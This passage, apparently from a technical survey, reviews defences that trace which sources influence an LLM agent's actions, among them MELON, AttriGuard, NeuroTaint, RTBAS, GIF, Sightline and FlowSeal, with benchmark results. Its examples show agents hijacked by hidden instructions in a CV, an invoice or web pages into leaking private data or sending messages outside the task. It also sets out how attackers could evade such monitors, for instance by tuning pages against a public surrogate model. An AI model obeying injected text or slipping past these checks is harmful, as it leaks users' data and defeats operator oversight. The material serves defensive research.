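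Random sampling causes the opposite error. If an agent sends a certain email in 80% of runs whatever a page says, one run with the page and one without it will disagree 32% of the time. Repeating the test helps, but 20 runs of each kind still leave a standard error of about 0.13, so a measured influence of 0.2 could be chance. With 20 sources, explaining one action takes 420 runs, 20 with each source removed and 20 with nothing removed.

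### Re-running the agent to catch injections

Even a perfect influence score does not show whether a source was allowed to have that influence. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to read a web page and email Alice if the page is in English and Bob otherwise. The page determines who gets the email, as the user intended. *Influence Is Not Authority* (2026) is about this problem, in which causal signals make legitimate tool use look like an attack.

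*MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) detects attacks using the idea that a hijacked agent's actions no longer depend much on its user's request. At each step, it runs the agent a second time with the same tool results but replaces the user's request with a neutral task that normally needs no tools. If the second run still makes a tool call, the call probably came from an instruction in the results. MELON stores these calls and raises an alarm if the real agent makes a similar one, even at a later step. It ignores calls that appear only in the second run, because the instructions behind them did not divert the real agent.

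AttriGuard runs the agent a second time with the same user request, but rewrites the outside content to weaken anything that works as an instruction while trying to preserve the facts. If the proposed tool call disappears in the second run, AttriGuard blocks it. It gives the second run the history of the first, so that only the outside content differs and the runs don't diverge for unrelated reasons. It also compares the meaning of the calls instead of their exact wording, since an email's subject line may vary by chance but a changed recipient matters.

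The invoice with the attacker's bank account number would probably get past both MELON and AttriGuard. The invoice contains no instruction, so nothing in MELON's second run would prompt a payment. AttriGuard's second run would pay the same account because the number looks like a fact the task needs.

He et al. reported that AttriGuard stopped every fixed attack on two test sets, AgentDojo and ASB, while losing about 3% of ordinary tasks and doubling token use. Du, Chaudhari et al. (2026) later tested it in *RATION* and got less favourable results. Each cell below gives the share of attacks that succeeded, then the share of tasks the agent completed when not under attack.

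| Test set | Agent's model | No defence | MELON | AttriGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DTap | GPT-5.4 | 38.7% / 80.7% | 27.8% / 63.2% | 26.6% / 70.0% |
| AgentDyn | GPT-4.1 | 53.7% / 68.3% | 2.2% / 8.3% | 1.7% / 36.7% |
| AgentDojo | GPT-4.1 | 62.5% / 86.0% | 3.4% / 76.5% | 2.5% / 78.2% |
| ASB | GPT-4.1 | 46.8% / 77.8% | 37.8% / 81.5% | 36.7% / 79.5% |

MELON and AttriGuard both work well on AgentDojo, the oldest of these test sets and the one their designers tested them on. Both stop nearly all attacks on AgentDyn, but MELON also stops most of the useful work and AttriGuard stops almost half of it. AgentDyn's tasks require an agent to change its plan based on what it finds, so a legitimate action can depend on outside content as much as an attack does. More than a quarter of attacks succeeded on DTap, where an automated attacker wrote the injections instead of using fixed templates.

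The results on ASB are hard to reconcile, because no attacks succeeded against AttriGuard in one paper and 36.7% succeeded in the other. Du and colleagues built a competing defence and may have configured AttriGuard less well than its designers would. Different models or attacks could also explain part of the gap. Until someone finds the cause, an operator should not rely on either figure.

He et al. also tested attackers who knew how AttriGuard worked and could keep adjusting their text. With Gemini 2.5, these attackers succeeded in 6.6% of cases, compared with at least 29.5% for the other defences in that test. The researchers do not claim that AttriGuard is provably secure. Du et al. took attacks tuned against their own system and replayed them on DTap's telecom tasks. In one set, 56% succeeded against AttriGuard and 64.5% against an undefended agent. The attacks that had beaten Du et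 al.'s system mostly used tool descriptions. AttriGuard weakens only tool results, so an instruction in a tool description would affect both of its runs in the same way.

On the telecom tasks, MELON used about 1.4 times as many tokens as the undefended agent, and so did AttriGuard.

### Matching the text

The cheapest evidence of influence is that part of a source appears in the output. Cai and colleagues built an auditing tool, NeuroTaint, that applies four text checks in order of cost:

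- **Marker.** NeuroTaint adds a random code to each tool result and looks for the code in later actions.
- **Shared wording.** It measures how much of the text the source and the action have in common, relative to the shorter of the two.
- **Shared meaning.** A small model turns each text into a list of numbers, or embedding, and NeuroTaint checks whether the two lists point in similar directions.
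- **Passages.** It repeats the comparison of meaning on short passages, because one hostile paragraph barely affects the embedding of a long page.

Paraphrase defeats the first two checks, and repeated paraphrase can defeat all four. Of NeuroTaint's 13 misses in its main test, seven came after the agent had reworded a source several times. Text matching also fails when an output is very short. For example, "Tier 4" shares no words with a salary spreadsheet, even though it depends on the number of rows. Text matching can also miss the influence of a page that persuades an agent to choose a different tool, because the agent doesn't have to quote the page.

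Similarity also produces false alarms, because two texts on the same subject resemble each other even if neither came from the other. NeuroTaint flagged all 14 harmless cases of this kind in the same test.

### Asking a second model

A language model can read the sources and the output and judge which sources the output draws on. The agent that produced the output should not make this judgment itself. He and colleagues point out that a hijacked agent can invent a respectable reason for what it did.

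Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary*, give judges a fixed vocabulary. They studied programs that insert values into a prompt and use the model's reply, and they developed 25 labels for what happens to each value. Most of the labels correspond to one of five levels of preservation:

| Level | What survives | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | The wording | A phrase copied into the answer |
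| 3 | The meaning | "Fix the login bug" becomes "resolve the authentication issue" |
| 2 | The main points | A 500-word document becomes two sentences |
| 1 | A signal | A product review becomes a score of 4 |
| 0 | Nothing visible | The answer shows no trace of the value |

The labels also distinguish prose, structured data and executable code, since a hostile command does more harm in a script than in a sentence. Three models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek-v4) labelled 8,119 values separately, then saw each other's reasons and could revise their labels. Xu and colleagues kept each label that at least two models chose. A value counts as having no influence only if all its labels mean that the model ignored it, refused to use it or lacked what it needed to use it.

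Only 7% of values met that condition, so most restrictions would stay in place. Some of the exclusions may also be wrong. Human reviewers checked a smaller sample in which 30 pairs of a value and a dangerous operation were labeled "ignored". In four of those pairs, they found that an attacker who controlled the value could reach the operation. A prompt that seems to leave no trace in the answer may still affect its style.

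Xu and colleagues used the labels to predict which values could reach dangerous operations, such as running a command. Their method scored an F1 of 0.817 on 353 pairs, compared with 0.475 for assuming that everything flows. It produced 204 fewer false alarms than that assumption, but the "no influence" labels applied to at most 38 of the harmless pairs. Most of the gain must therefore have come from a second step, in which a model traced the reply through the rest of the program.

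### NeuroTaint and TaintBench

NeuroTaint combines the text checks with a judge. It attaches a label to each piece of outside data that records the source, the time and a confidence score from 0 to 1, then looks for three classes of flow:

- **Explicit content.** Part of the source appears in the action, perhaps reworded. In one case a hidden instruction leads an agent to put a patient's diagnosis into a research memo in its own words.
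- **Implicit control.** The source changes which action the agent takes but does not appear in it. A poisoned search result makes an agent send its findings to an outside address instead of running code.
- **Delayed reuse.** The agent saves the data and uses it in a later session. A confidential forecast stored on Monday could appear in a report on Thursday.

If the text checks find nothing, NeuroTaint shows the judge the agent's history with one source replaced by neutral text, and the judge predicts whether the agent would still have taken the action. This takes one call per source, averaging 457 tokens. Cai and colleagues describe one example as querying the agent again, but the prompt they print only requests a prediction, so the method estimates the effect of removing a source without testing it. Duplicates could also mislead the judge, because only one source is replaced at a time.

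The confidence scores are not calibrated, so they cannot serve directly as risk weights. A score of 0.7 might be a similarity between two embeddings or the judge's self-reported certainty.

Cai and colleagues built a benchmark, TaintBench, because they knew of none that labelled such flows. It has 400 scenarios, 20 on each of 20 agent frameworks, and data flows from source to sink in half of them. NeuroTaint's F1 was 0.928, with 13 missed flows and 16 false alarms. FIDES, the planner with strict labels, scored 0.522. The table shows which flows each system detected.

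| Evidence needed to find the flow | Scenarios | NeuroTaint | FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact marker | 15 | 15 | 9 |
| Shared wording | 45 | 45 | 36 |
| Shared meaning | 85 | 75 | 40 |
| Several passages | 15 | 15 | 6 |
| Effect on the choice of action | 40 | 37 | 17 |

The comparison is much less informative than it looks. FIDES was designed to block actions, not to trace their origins afterwards. A detector that flagged all 400 scenarios would have scored 0.667, higher than FIDES. Under the strict rule, every action after an untrusted page counts as tainted, so FIDES should have missed few flows within a session. The tested version instead looked for known paths between tools, and it flagged nothing on four of the frameworks. The two systems scored almost the same on two older sets of attacks, InjecAgent and ToolEmu.

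There are also reasons to doubt the 0.928. The people who designed the detector also wrote the scenarios, reusing templates across the frameworks. NeuroTaint normally treated a similarity of 0.60 as a match, but Cai and colleagues say they used a stricter threshold of 0.95 for "safe-control policies". If these are the harmless scenarios, as the name suggests, the detector was less likely to raise an alarm in the cases where an alarm would count against it.

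NeuroTaint's main test used GPT-4.1 mini as the agent. When Claude Opus 4.6 was the agent instead, NeuroTaint's F1 fell to 0.678, mostly because it found fewer flows. The drop does not show that the detector got worse, because TaintBench labels a scenario by what should happen in it. A stronger agent often ignores the injection, so there may be no flow to find.

NeuroTaint adds about a quarter of a second for each run it examines, but it works from the finished log, so it can show an operator which page led to a leak only after the email has been sent.

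## Estimating influence from inside the model

The tests in the previous section use only a model's inputs and outputs. An operator who runs an open model can also examine the computation in between. Three systems, RTBAS, GIF and Sightline, examine different parts of this computation, and their results conflict in places.

### Attention, gradients and the output distribution

Most language models are transformers, which represent each token as a long list of numbers, called its embedding, and update that list layer by layer. Each layer contains several attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. For each token, a head assigns weights that sum to 1 to that token and the ones before it, then adds their information to the token's embedding in those proportions. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, has 32 heads in each of its 36 layers, or 1,152 in total. The other steps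 in a layer handle each token separately, so a web page early in the context can affect a later word only through attention.

After the last layer, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. These probabilities are the output distribution for the next token.

A gradient measures how much an output would change if an input changed very slightly. For text, the gradient is measured on the numbers in the embedding, because words themselves cannot change slightly. The software works backwards through the network from the output and finds the effect of every input number in one pass.

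### RTBAS: hiding what the next step does not need

Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *RTBAS*, add a screener to an agent that tracks labels. Before each step, the screener decides which parts of the history the step depends on. The agent then proceeds as follows:

1. The system combines the labels of the parts that the screener selected.
2. It blanks out every other part whose label is more restrictive than the combined label.
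3. The model writes its next tool call from what is left.
4. If the combined label breaks the policy for that tool, the system asks the user to approve the call.

In the salary example, the system would hide the vendor's page and the spreadsheet, let the message to Dana go out, and ask the employee about the email that names the price tier.

One version of the screener is a second language model that marks the relevant parts. The other uses attention. It gives each input token a score of

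Σ |a × ∂L/∂a|,

where *a* is a head's attention weight from the output to that token, and *L* is the loss, which is high when the model finds the output surprising. The sum covers all heads and estimates how much more surprising the output would be if the token were hidden. A small neural network then looks at the scores across a passage and decides whether the output depends on it. Zhong and colleagues trained this network on 40 test cases, and it was right 81% of the time on data it had not seen.

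A wrong decision by the screener should not cause a leak. If the screener wrongly leaves out the spreadsheet, the model writes the email without seeing any salaries, and the task may fail. If it wrongly includes it, the agent asks the user an unnecessary question. But as with permissive propagation, the choice of label can itself leak information, here through whether the agent stops to ask.

The tests used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, on 629 attacked cases from AgentDojo, and the system refused any call that needed approval. It blocked every attack that broke its policy, but it did not track one possible injection in text the user had written, because that text was labelled as trusted. Under attack, task completion fell by less than 1% with the judging model and by 3% with attention. Without attacks, it fell by 10% and 7.4%. These figures better measure how much the defence reduces task completion,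 since in the attacked cases injections had probably already disrupted the undefended agent. On the Slack tasks, which often require acting on untrusted web pages, the agent completed only 22% with the judging model and 33% with attention.

Zhong and colleagues also wrote 37 tasks involving private data, such as booking a flight with a stored credit card. The table shows how often each method made the wrong decision about asking the user.

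| Method | Asked unnecessarily | Failed to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ask before every tool call | 11 of 37 | 0 of 37 |
| Hide all private data and never ask | 0 of 37 | 19 of 37 |
| RTBAS with a judging model | 3 of 37 | 4 of 37 |
| RTBAS with attention | 6 of 37 | 4 of 37 |

When RTBAS fails to prompt the user, it hides data that the task needed, so the task usually fails. The attention screener was much less successful at identifying exactly which kinds of private data a call used. It got the full set right 57.3% of the time, compared with 70% for the judge and 56.7% for assuming that everything flows. Both versions roughly doubled the time and tokens the agent used on banking tasks.

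### GIF: adding noise to a passage

RTBAS determines whether an output depends on a passage. In *GIF* (Geometric Information Flow), Štorek, Holzer and colleagues (2026) try to measure how much it depends. They add a little random noise to the passage's embeddings and estimate how much someone who sees the next token could learn about that noise. If the noise barely changes the model's probabilities, the token reveals almost nothing about the passage, and larger changes mean it reveals more.

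The exact amount is too expensive to calculate for a large model. GIF therefore replaces the model with a Gaussian channel, a simple system that multiplies its input by a fixed matrix and adds random noise in the shape of a bell curve. The amount of information that passes through such a channel has an exact formula:

GIF = ½ log₂ det(I + τM), with M = JᵀWᵀFWJ.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| τ | The variance of the noise added to each number in the passage's embeddings |
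| J | How a small change in those embeddings changes the model's final internal state |
| W | The matrix that turns the final internal state into logits |
| F | How strongly a change in the logits changes the next-token probabilities |
| M | The combined effect of the passage on those probabilities |
| I | The identity matrix, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere |
| det | The determinant, a single number calculated from a matrix |
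| ᵀ | The transpose, which swaps a matrix's rows and columns |

F is the Fisher information matrix. If p is the list of next-token probabilities, F = diag(p) − ppᵀ, where diag(p) has the probabilities on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. GIF needs F to measure how far a distribution has moved. That distance is zero when nothing has changed and positive otherwise, so its gradient at the starting point is always zero, and GIF has to use its curvature, which F gives. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) uses the same curvature to find influential tokens, but keeps only the direction with the strongest effect.

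The formula is easier to read as a sum. M can be split into independent directions in which noise might push the passage. If their strengths are λ₁, λ₂ and so on, then

GIF = ½ Σ log₂(1 + τλᵢ).

A passage with one direction of strength 3 scores ½ log₂ 4, or 1 bit, when τ is 1, and 2 bits when τ is 5. The score therefore depends on the amount of noise, which the operator chooses.

### The hiring example

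Štorek and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent that screens job applicants. Its system prompt tells it to advance only candidates with at least five years of professional experience in Python and machine learning. One applicant has two years of JavaScript and some Python. The CV contains a hidden instruction to recommend the applicant at a salary of $200,000 regardless of the criteria, and the agent follows it.

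GIF estimates that 82 bits flow into the recommendation from the hidden instruction, 27 from the system prompt and 16 from the remaining text. The instruction accounts for about two-thirds of the total, so the applicant's text had more effect on the result than the employer's criteria.

As with the tests in the previous section, a high score does not show whether the influence was allowed, since an honest CV should also influence a hiring recommendation. But GIF can score the instruction separately from the rest of the CV, so a reviewer can see that the most influential passage is an instruction.

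Scoring passages separately can also reveal attacks that partly succeed. In one AgentDojo run, the injected instruction was to send the text of a certain email to an outside address. The agent sent the wrong text to that address, so the benchmark counted the attack as a failure. GIF attributed 31% of the flow into the address to the injection.

### What the machine-checked proof covers

Štorek and colleagues checked their mathematics with the proof checker Lean. The main result is

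I(U; Y) ≤ GIF + o(τ) as τ → 0,

where U is the noise, Y is the next token and I(U; Y) is the true amount of information that Y reveals about U. The term o(τ) stands for an error that shrinks faster than τ does. In other words, GIF does not underestimate the flow when the noise is small enough.

The proof assumes that the model behaves smoothly near the prompt. It covers how random noise in the embeddings of one passage affects one output token, but not the effect of replacing a passage with different words, however similar they look to a person. It also gives no limit on what a reader could learn about an actual salary, because a salary is not small random noise. Lean checked the theorem, but not the software or any particular language model.

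The software also estimates the score by sending random test vectors through the model and back, then using the results to estimate the sum of the strengths λᵢ. The guarantee therefore holds only with a certain probability. The paper's formula requires 402 test vectors for each passage and output token to get within 10% of the true sum with 99% probability. The proof assumes that this sampling method is accurate.

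### How well GIF finds the source of a problem

Štorek and colleagues tested GIF with six open models as agents on AgentDojo, MSB (a set of attacks on tool-using agents) and AgentDAM (web tasks in which an agent may leak private data). For each action, GIF ranked the tokens in the context by influence, and the researchers counted how many of the top 10 or top 50 belonged to a known injection or known private data. They then checked whether this count was higher in runs where the agent broke the policy.

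The table shows the average AUROC over the six models for the top 10 and top 50 tokens. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen bad run scores above a randomly chosen good one, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Method | AgentDojo | MSB | AgentDAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| GIF | 0.82 / 0.91 | 0.87 / 0.92 | 0.67 / 0.75 |
| GIF⁻ | 0.79 / 0.90 | 0.87 / 0.92 | 0.66 / 0.74 |
| RTBAS, attention | 0.63 / 0.84 | 0.56 / 0.76 | 0.55 / 0.57 |

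GIF⁻ is a simpler version that measures only the effect on the logit of the token the model chose. It did almost as well as the full method. Both were better at detecting injections than leaks of private data.

The paper also compares GIF with GPT-5.5, which was asked to identify the influential tokens on a sample of the runs. GIF's average AUROC over all the cutoffs was 11.2% higher than GPT-5.5's, and GIF cost about $16 per agent model, compared with $148 for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 did better on some measures when Gemma 4 31B was the agent.

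The paper claims near-perfect recall, meaning that GIF misses almost no violations even without a second check. The results for GIF alone do not establish this, because AUROC summarises performance across all thresholds, whereas recall depends on the threshold an operator picks. The test also used the known location of each injection or secret, which a deployed system would not have.

GIF is more practical as a way of choosing what a second model should read. In another test, it picked the one to three most influential passages for each action and passed them to a judging model with the user's task and the proposed action. Judges given these passages scored 0.97 to 1.22 times as well as the same judges given the full history. Token use fell by 63 to 73% on AgentDojo and MSB with one passage, but by only about 20% on AgentDAM, because that agent keeps little history. With three passages, the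 small Qwen 3 8B matched GPT-5.5 on AgentDojo and MSB at less than one-eightieth of the cost.

### Sightline: telling what a model reads from what it uses

*Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) also uses attention. It works on programs that insert values, such as a customer's question or a retrieved document, into a prompt. For each recorded call, it decides whether the output used each value. It learns from labels produced in the same way as those in the previous section's study of judging models, which Xu also led.

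Sightline runs the model once over the recorded prompt and output, and records each head's attention to each value. For every head, it keeps the average, the highest amount at any output token, and the value's share of the head's attention to the whole prompt. This gives 3,456 numbers per value for Qwen3-8B. A logistic regression, a simple statistical model that learns a positive or negative weight for each number, then combines them into one score.

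Xu and colleagues prove that, for small changes, a value can affect the output only through heads that attend to it. But a model may attend to a value without using it, and one head can even cancel out what another has copied. In the paper's opening example, a prompt contains a query, which decides the answer, and a delimiter, which only separates pieces of text. The model attends to both, but Sightline scores the query at +5.7 and the delimiter at −6.7.

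Accuracy fell by 6.6 to 13.7 points when the researchers averaged the heads within each layer instead of keeping them separate. This may help explain why attention did badly in the GIF study but well in Sightline, since the RTBAS score adds all the heads together. The tasks also differed: GIF ranked the tokens behind an agent's action, while Sightline decided whether a program's output used a value. Each team also wrote its own version of the rival methods.

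The main test covered prompts from 2,103 groups of related software projects that were not in Sightline's training data. Real values were not available, so a language model filled in plausible ones. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1 labeled which values each output used. Sightline's accuracy on this test therefore mostly measures its agreement with those three models. In a separate check that did not rely on them, the researchers planted unique names, words, numbers and web addresses in prompts, and Sightline detected all 476 that appeared word for word in an output.

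### Choosing a miss rate in advance

Sightline's score needs a threshold below which the system drops a value's label. Xu and colleagues set it by conformal calibration, a method that turns any score into a decision with a chosen error rate. To limit missed flows to a fraction α, they do the following:

1. Collect labelled examples from n groups of projects that Sightline was not trained on.
2. Pick one value at random from each group that the output really used, and record its score.
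3. Sort the n scores from lowest to highest.
4. Use the score in position k as the threshold, where k is α(n + 1) rounded down.

With 999 groups and α = 1%, k is 10, so the threshold is the tenth-lowest score. If a new project resembles the old ones, the score of a value used in it is equally likely to fall in any of the 1,000 possible positions among the old scores. The chance that it falls below the threshold, and that Sightline misses the flow, is therefore at most 10 in 1,000. A poor score gives the same miss rate but lets Sightline drop few labels.

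A 1% limit requires at least 99 groups. With fewer, k is zero and the system cannot drop any labels. The limit applies to the average miss rate over possible calibration sets, so an unlucky set can give a higher rate. With a stricter threshold, which keeps the miss rate within 1% in at least 90% of calibrations, Sightline dropped fewer of the unnecessary labels, between 33.7% and 58.0%.

The method's central assumption is that old and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would make no statistical difference. Calls within one project can resemble each other to any degree without violating this assumption, because the method counts projects, not calls. But if an operator calibrates the threshold on customer-service prompts and then uses it on medical records, the 1% figure no longer has mathematical support.

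The table shows the percentage of unnecessary labels that each method dropped when calibrated to miss about 1% of real flows.

| Method | Qwen3-8B | Granite 4.2 3B | Gemma 4 E2B | Nemotron 3 Nano 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sightline | 65.6% | 58.5% | 61.6% | 43.9% |
| Best of seven other methods | 29.4% | 22.4% | 37.7% | 26.8% |
| GIF, over 32 output tokens | 0.6% | 0.9% | 1.3% | 12.1% |

Nemotron does worst partly because only 4 of its 42 layers use attention. When Xu and colleagues calibrated on a different collection of projects, Sightline still dropped 43.8 to 60.1% of unnecessary labels and missed about 1% of real flows. This suggests the method tolerates a modest change in the data.

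These percentages are shares of the unused values, which made up only 12 to 14% of the values in these programs, so Sightline removed labels from roughly 5 to 9% of all values. An agent that has read twenty pages and needs only two of them would have far more labels to remove.

### When the model is certain

GIF's figures in that table are low because gradients in general measure only the effect of small changes to the input. Suppose the assistant picks the fourth price tier with a probability of 99.9% because the spreadsheet lists 212 employees. A little noise in the spreadsheet's embeddings will not change the choice, so GIF finds almost no flow. But the answer depends entirely on the spreadsheet, and the assistant would have picked a different tier if the spreadsheet had listed 900 employees.

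Xu and colleagues prove that both the gradient and the total effect that GIF measures must shrink as a model becomes more confident. If p is the probability of the chosen token, the gradient of log p is at most a constant times 1 − p, and so is the total effect. At 99.9% confidence, each limit is a thousandth of its constant. In their simplest example, a model chooses between two tokens, and the first has a logit of 20u. When u is 1, the gradient is only about 0.00000004, even though changing u to −1 would make the model choose the other token.

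For about one in five of its outputs, Qwen3-8B gave more than 99% of the probability to the token it produced. On the most confident fifth of outputs, GIF had an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.75, compared with 0.91 to 0.96 for Sightline. Confident outputs also make GIF's threshold hard to calibrate, because a threshold low enough to catch the real flows in them removes few unnecessary labels. When GIF was allowed to miss 5% of real flows, all its misses were among the most confident outputs, and it still kept 88.9% of the unnecessary labels.

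This objection is consistent with the proof behind GIF. The flow from small random noise is close to zero when the model is certain, but an operator wants to know whether different content would have changed the answer. *Jacobian Scopes* offers some support for the objection, since it recommends its Fisher-based score for tasks such as translation, where several next words could be correct.

GIF came out before Sightline and does not answer the objection, but research on a different problem offers a partial answer. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) examines which training examples shaped a model's answer, a problem where gradients shrink by the same factor of 1 − p. It proposes measuring the change in log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), instead of log p. When confidence rises from 99% to 99.9%, log p increases by only 0.009, while the log-odds rise from 4.6 to 6.9. The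 gradient of the log-odds with respect to the logits does not vanish, however certain the model is.

GIF⁻ already avoids the factor in a similar way because it measures a logit. It performed almost as well as GIF in the original tests, but Xu and colleagues did not include it in their own tests. A comparison on confident outputs would show how much of the problem GIF⁻ solves.

Neither change would solve the whole problem. Xu and colleagues also describe an attention head that gives a value a weight of only 0.000000002, although a different value there would attract nearly all the attention and reverse the output. A log-odds gradient would also be close to zero, since it has to pass through that head, and attention scores could fail for the same reason. The researchers found no such case among 11,746 real flows in Qwen3-8B, where at least 11 heads gave each used value a weight of 0.01 or more.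 But these were ordinary programs, with no inputs designed to escape attention.

### Small models that read for large ones

Customers cannot see the attention or gradients of commercial models, so all three systems run the same text through a small open model, called a surrogate, and measure that instead.

| System | Surrogate | Model that wrote the output | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTBAS | Phi-3-Mini | GPT-4o | The AgentDojo results above |
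| GIF | Qwen 3 0.6B | Qwen 3 32B and GPT OSS 120B | F1 of the final decisions changed by at most 0.7 points |
| Sightline | Each of its four models | Each of the other three | Accuracy changed by between −4.2 and +3.2 points |

The result for GIF is striking because the surrogate was up to 200 times smaller than the agent. But it concerns the final decisions of a judging model that looked at the passages GIF ranked highest, so it does not show that the surrogate and the agent would give a passage the same number of bits.

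A surrogate probably works because much influence is visible in the text. If an account number appears in both a web page and a payment, even a small model will connect the two. The surrogate's estimates may not transfer as well in harder cases. A large model can count the rows of a spreadsheet and pick a price tier, but a small model that cannot do the task may rely on the wrong part of the input. Xu and colleagues used only small open models to stand in for the closed one, so their results provide little evidence about the largest commercial systems. The proofs also apply only to the surrogate's own computation.

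A surrogate lets these methods run with fairly little compute. Sightline took 0.12 to 0.20 seconds per call, and GIF took 7 to 14 times as long. In the labelling study, each judging model took about 13 seconds to label each value, at a cost of about four cents.

### Average miss rates and deliberate attacks

Xu and colleagues also tested Sightline on an agent under attack, using 120 tool calls recorded from Qwen3-8B on AgentDojo. Sightline removed 50% of the label creep, compared with 38.3% for AttnTrace, another attention-based method, and at most 15.7% for the other six methods. They then applied a policy that blocks any call with consequences if it carries an untrusted label, and it blocked all 34 calls that carried out an attack.

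This is encouraging but weak evidence. By the rule of thumb for zero failures, the true rate could still be as high as 3/34, or about 9%. Even the three weakest methods let through at most one of the 34 calls on average, so the result hardly separates good methods from bad ones. The researchers also calibrated to a miss rate of 5%, not 1%. With some of their 106 recorded episodes held back for testing, too few would have remained for a 1% limit. The attacks were fixed in advance and did not try to evade Sightline.

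A guarantee about the average miss rate can fail against a deliberate attacker. Suppose one kind of web page makes up 1% of the calibration cases, and Sightline misses every page of that kind and nothing else. Its average miss rate is 1%, as promised, but an attacker who discovers this will use only that kind of page and succeed every time. Exchangeability fails once somebody chooses inputs to cause a miss.

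Calibrating separately for different groups helps a little. With a separate threshold for each level of confidence, for example, Sightline kept the miss rate below 1% in each quintile of the outputs. But this protects only groups that the operator has thought of. If the surrogate is public, an attacker can also download it and adjust a page until the surrogate no longer responds to the page's instructions but the agent still follows them.

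The average has a clear meaning when nobody is attacking. If an assistant uses private data in 10,000 ordinary calls that resemble the calibration data, an operator can expect to lose the label in about 100 of them. That loss rate may be acceptable for lunch preferences but not for medical records.

For untrusted content, a safer design would use Sightline as the screener in a system like RTBAS and have the model write the action again without the pages that Sightline classifies as unused. If Sightline missed a page that had influenced the action, the result would then usually be a failed task instead of a successful attack, though the model would have to run a second time.

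### Whether the scores can serve as risk weights

A GIF score is measured in bits, but it cannot serve directly as a risk weight. It depends on the operator's choice of τ, and the bits describe noise in the embeddings, not facts about employees. A company willing to reveal three bits about its staff numbers therefore cannot compare that limit with GIF's estimate. GIF's fast method also gives only rough estimates. On 150 sample tokens, it ranked passages almost exactly as a full calculation did, but its scores were off by about 36% even at its most accurate setting. Štorek and colleagues use the rankings because the raw scores are not calibrated.

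Sightline's score is closer to a probability. A logistic regression converts +5.7 into 99.7% and −6.7 into 0.1%. But conformal calibration sets only the threshold, and does not establish that values scored at 0.1% were used one time in a thousand. The score also measures only whether an output used a value, not how much of it. An email counts as using the salary spreadsheet whether it reveals one salary or all of them.

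The 1% miss rate is the share of needed labels that Sightline drops, not the chance that a dropped label was needed. Of every 100 values in the test programs, the output used about 87 and did not use 13. Sightline misses about 0.9 of the 87 and correctly drops the labels of between 5.7 and 8.5 of the 13, so between 9 and 13% of the labels it drops belong to values that the output used. If an agent used only two of its twenty sources, and Sightline had the same miss rate and dropped half of the unnecessary labels, only about 0.2% of the dropped labels would belong to sources that the agent had used.

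An operator could use this share as the influence score aᵢ from the rules for combining weights. With a share of 10%, dropping the salary spreadsheet's label would lower its distrust weight from 0.01 to 0.001, not to zero. The vendor's page should keep its weight of 0.05 unless the assistant writes the email again without it, because its author may have written the page to go unnoticed.

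## Lowering a weight by redaction, release checks and human review

A weight never falls under the cautious propagation rules, so the assistant in the salary example could no longer send Dana a harmless message. A usable system needs ways to lower a weight, and each must rely on evidence that an attacker cannot supply.

Declassification relaxes a limit on who may see data, while endorsement raises the trust placed in it. Neither implies the other. For example, removing the names from a staff survey makes it less sensitive but leaves in place any instruction hidden in the comments.

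The right to lower a weight should belong to whoever answers for a mistake, such as the payroll manager for salaries, or to an operator who writes a rule in advance. The agent should not have it, because hostile text may have influenced the agent. Robust declassification similarly requires that untrusted data play no part in the decision to release a secret. Costa and colleagues describe a policy of this kind, which releases private data if the agent chose the action in a trusted context, on the assumption that the user intended it. That assumption is weak, because the agents that Lin and colleagues tested sent card numbers to an auditor with no attacker involved, and this policy would have allowed it.

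### Redaction

Redaction removes sensitive parts of a text, which justifies a lower weight because missing data cannot leak. It works best before the model reads anything. In the salary example, ordinary code could replace the spreadsheet with the number of rows, 212. The assistant can still choose a price tier, and the operator only has to decide how sensitive a staff count is. If the system redacts the finished email instead, the model has already read the salaries and may have reworded them.

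A redaction tool can miss data, as when a personal-data detector misses a column of bare numbers. The remaining data can also reveal what was removed. For example, a memo still identifies an employee if her name is removed but the phrase "our only employee in Oslo" is kept.

### Checks by ordinary code

A deterministic validator is code that tests a value against a fixed rule. Suppose an agent takes a delivery date from a vendor's email, and the code accepts only dates in the next 365 days. The vendor then has at most about 8.5 bits of control over the value, too few to encode an instruction. The code must pass on only the parsed date and discard the original text, or an instruction next to the date will get through. As with restricted answers from a quarantined model, the vendor's control adds up over many values.

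Such a check shows only that the value has the right form, so the vendor can still give a false date. The checksum in a bank account number catches typing errors, but an attacker's real account number passes. Comparing the number with the company's own supplier records gives much better evidence, provided the attacker cannot edit those records.

An approved address should lower the concern about who receives a message, but not about what is in it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to send an outside auditor summary totals only. A hidden instruction makes the agent copy raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv and send it to the auditor. The tool, the address and the file name are all acceptable, so checking them would not reveal the raw rows.

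### A release check outside the agent

Rules of this kind cannot judge free text. A second language model can, and Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, built a defence called FlowSeal around one. They wanted to protect a personal assistant from outsiders who talk it into revealing private records. Earlier defences told the assistant when to ask for consent, but the assistant had to recognise that it was being asked for private information. FlowSeal puts the enforcement in code outside the agent:

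1. The system registers each sensitive record with its owner and the people allowed to receive it.
2. Code called an interceptor scans whatever the agent reads and notes which registered records it contains.
3. When the agent tries to write or share something, the interceptor looks up the recipient. It lets messages to approved recipients through, refuses blocked ones and sends the rest to a checker.
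4. The checker is a separate model call that sees only the protected records and the proposed output. It answers SAFE or BLOCKED.

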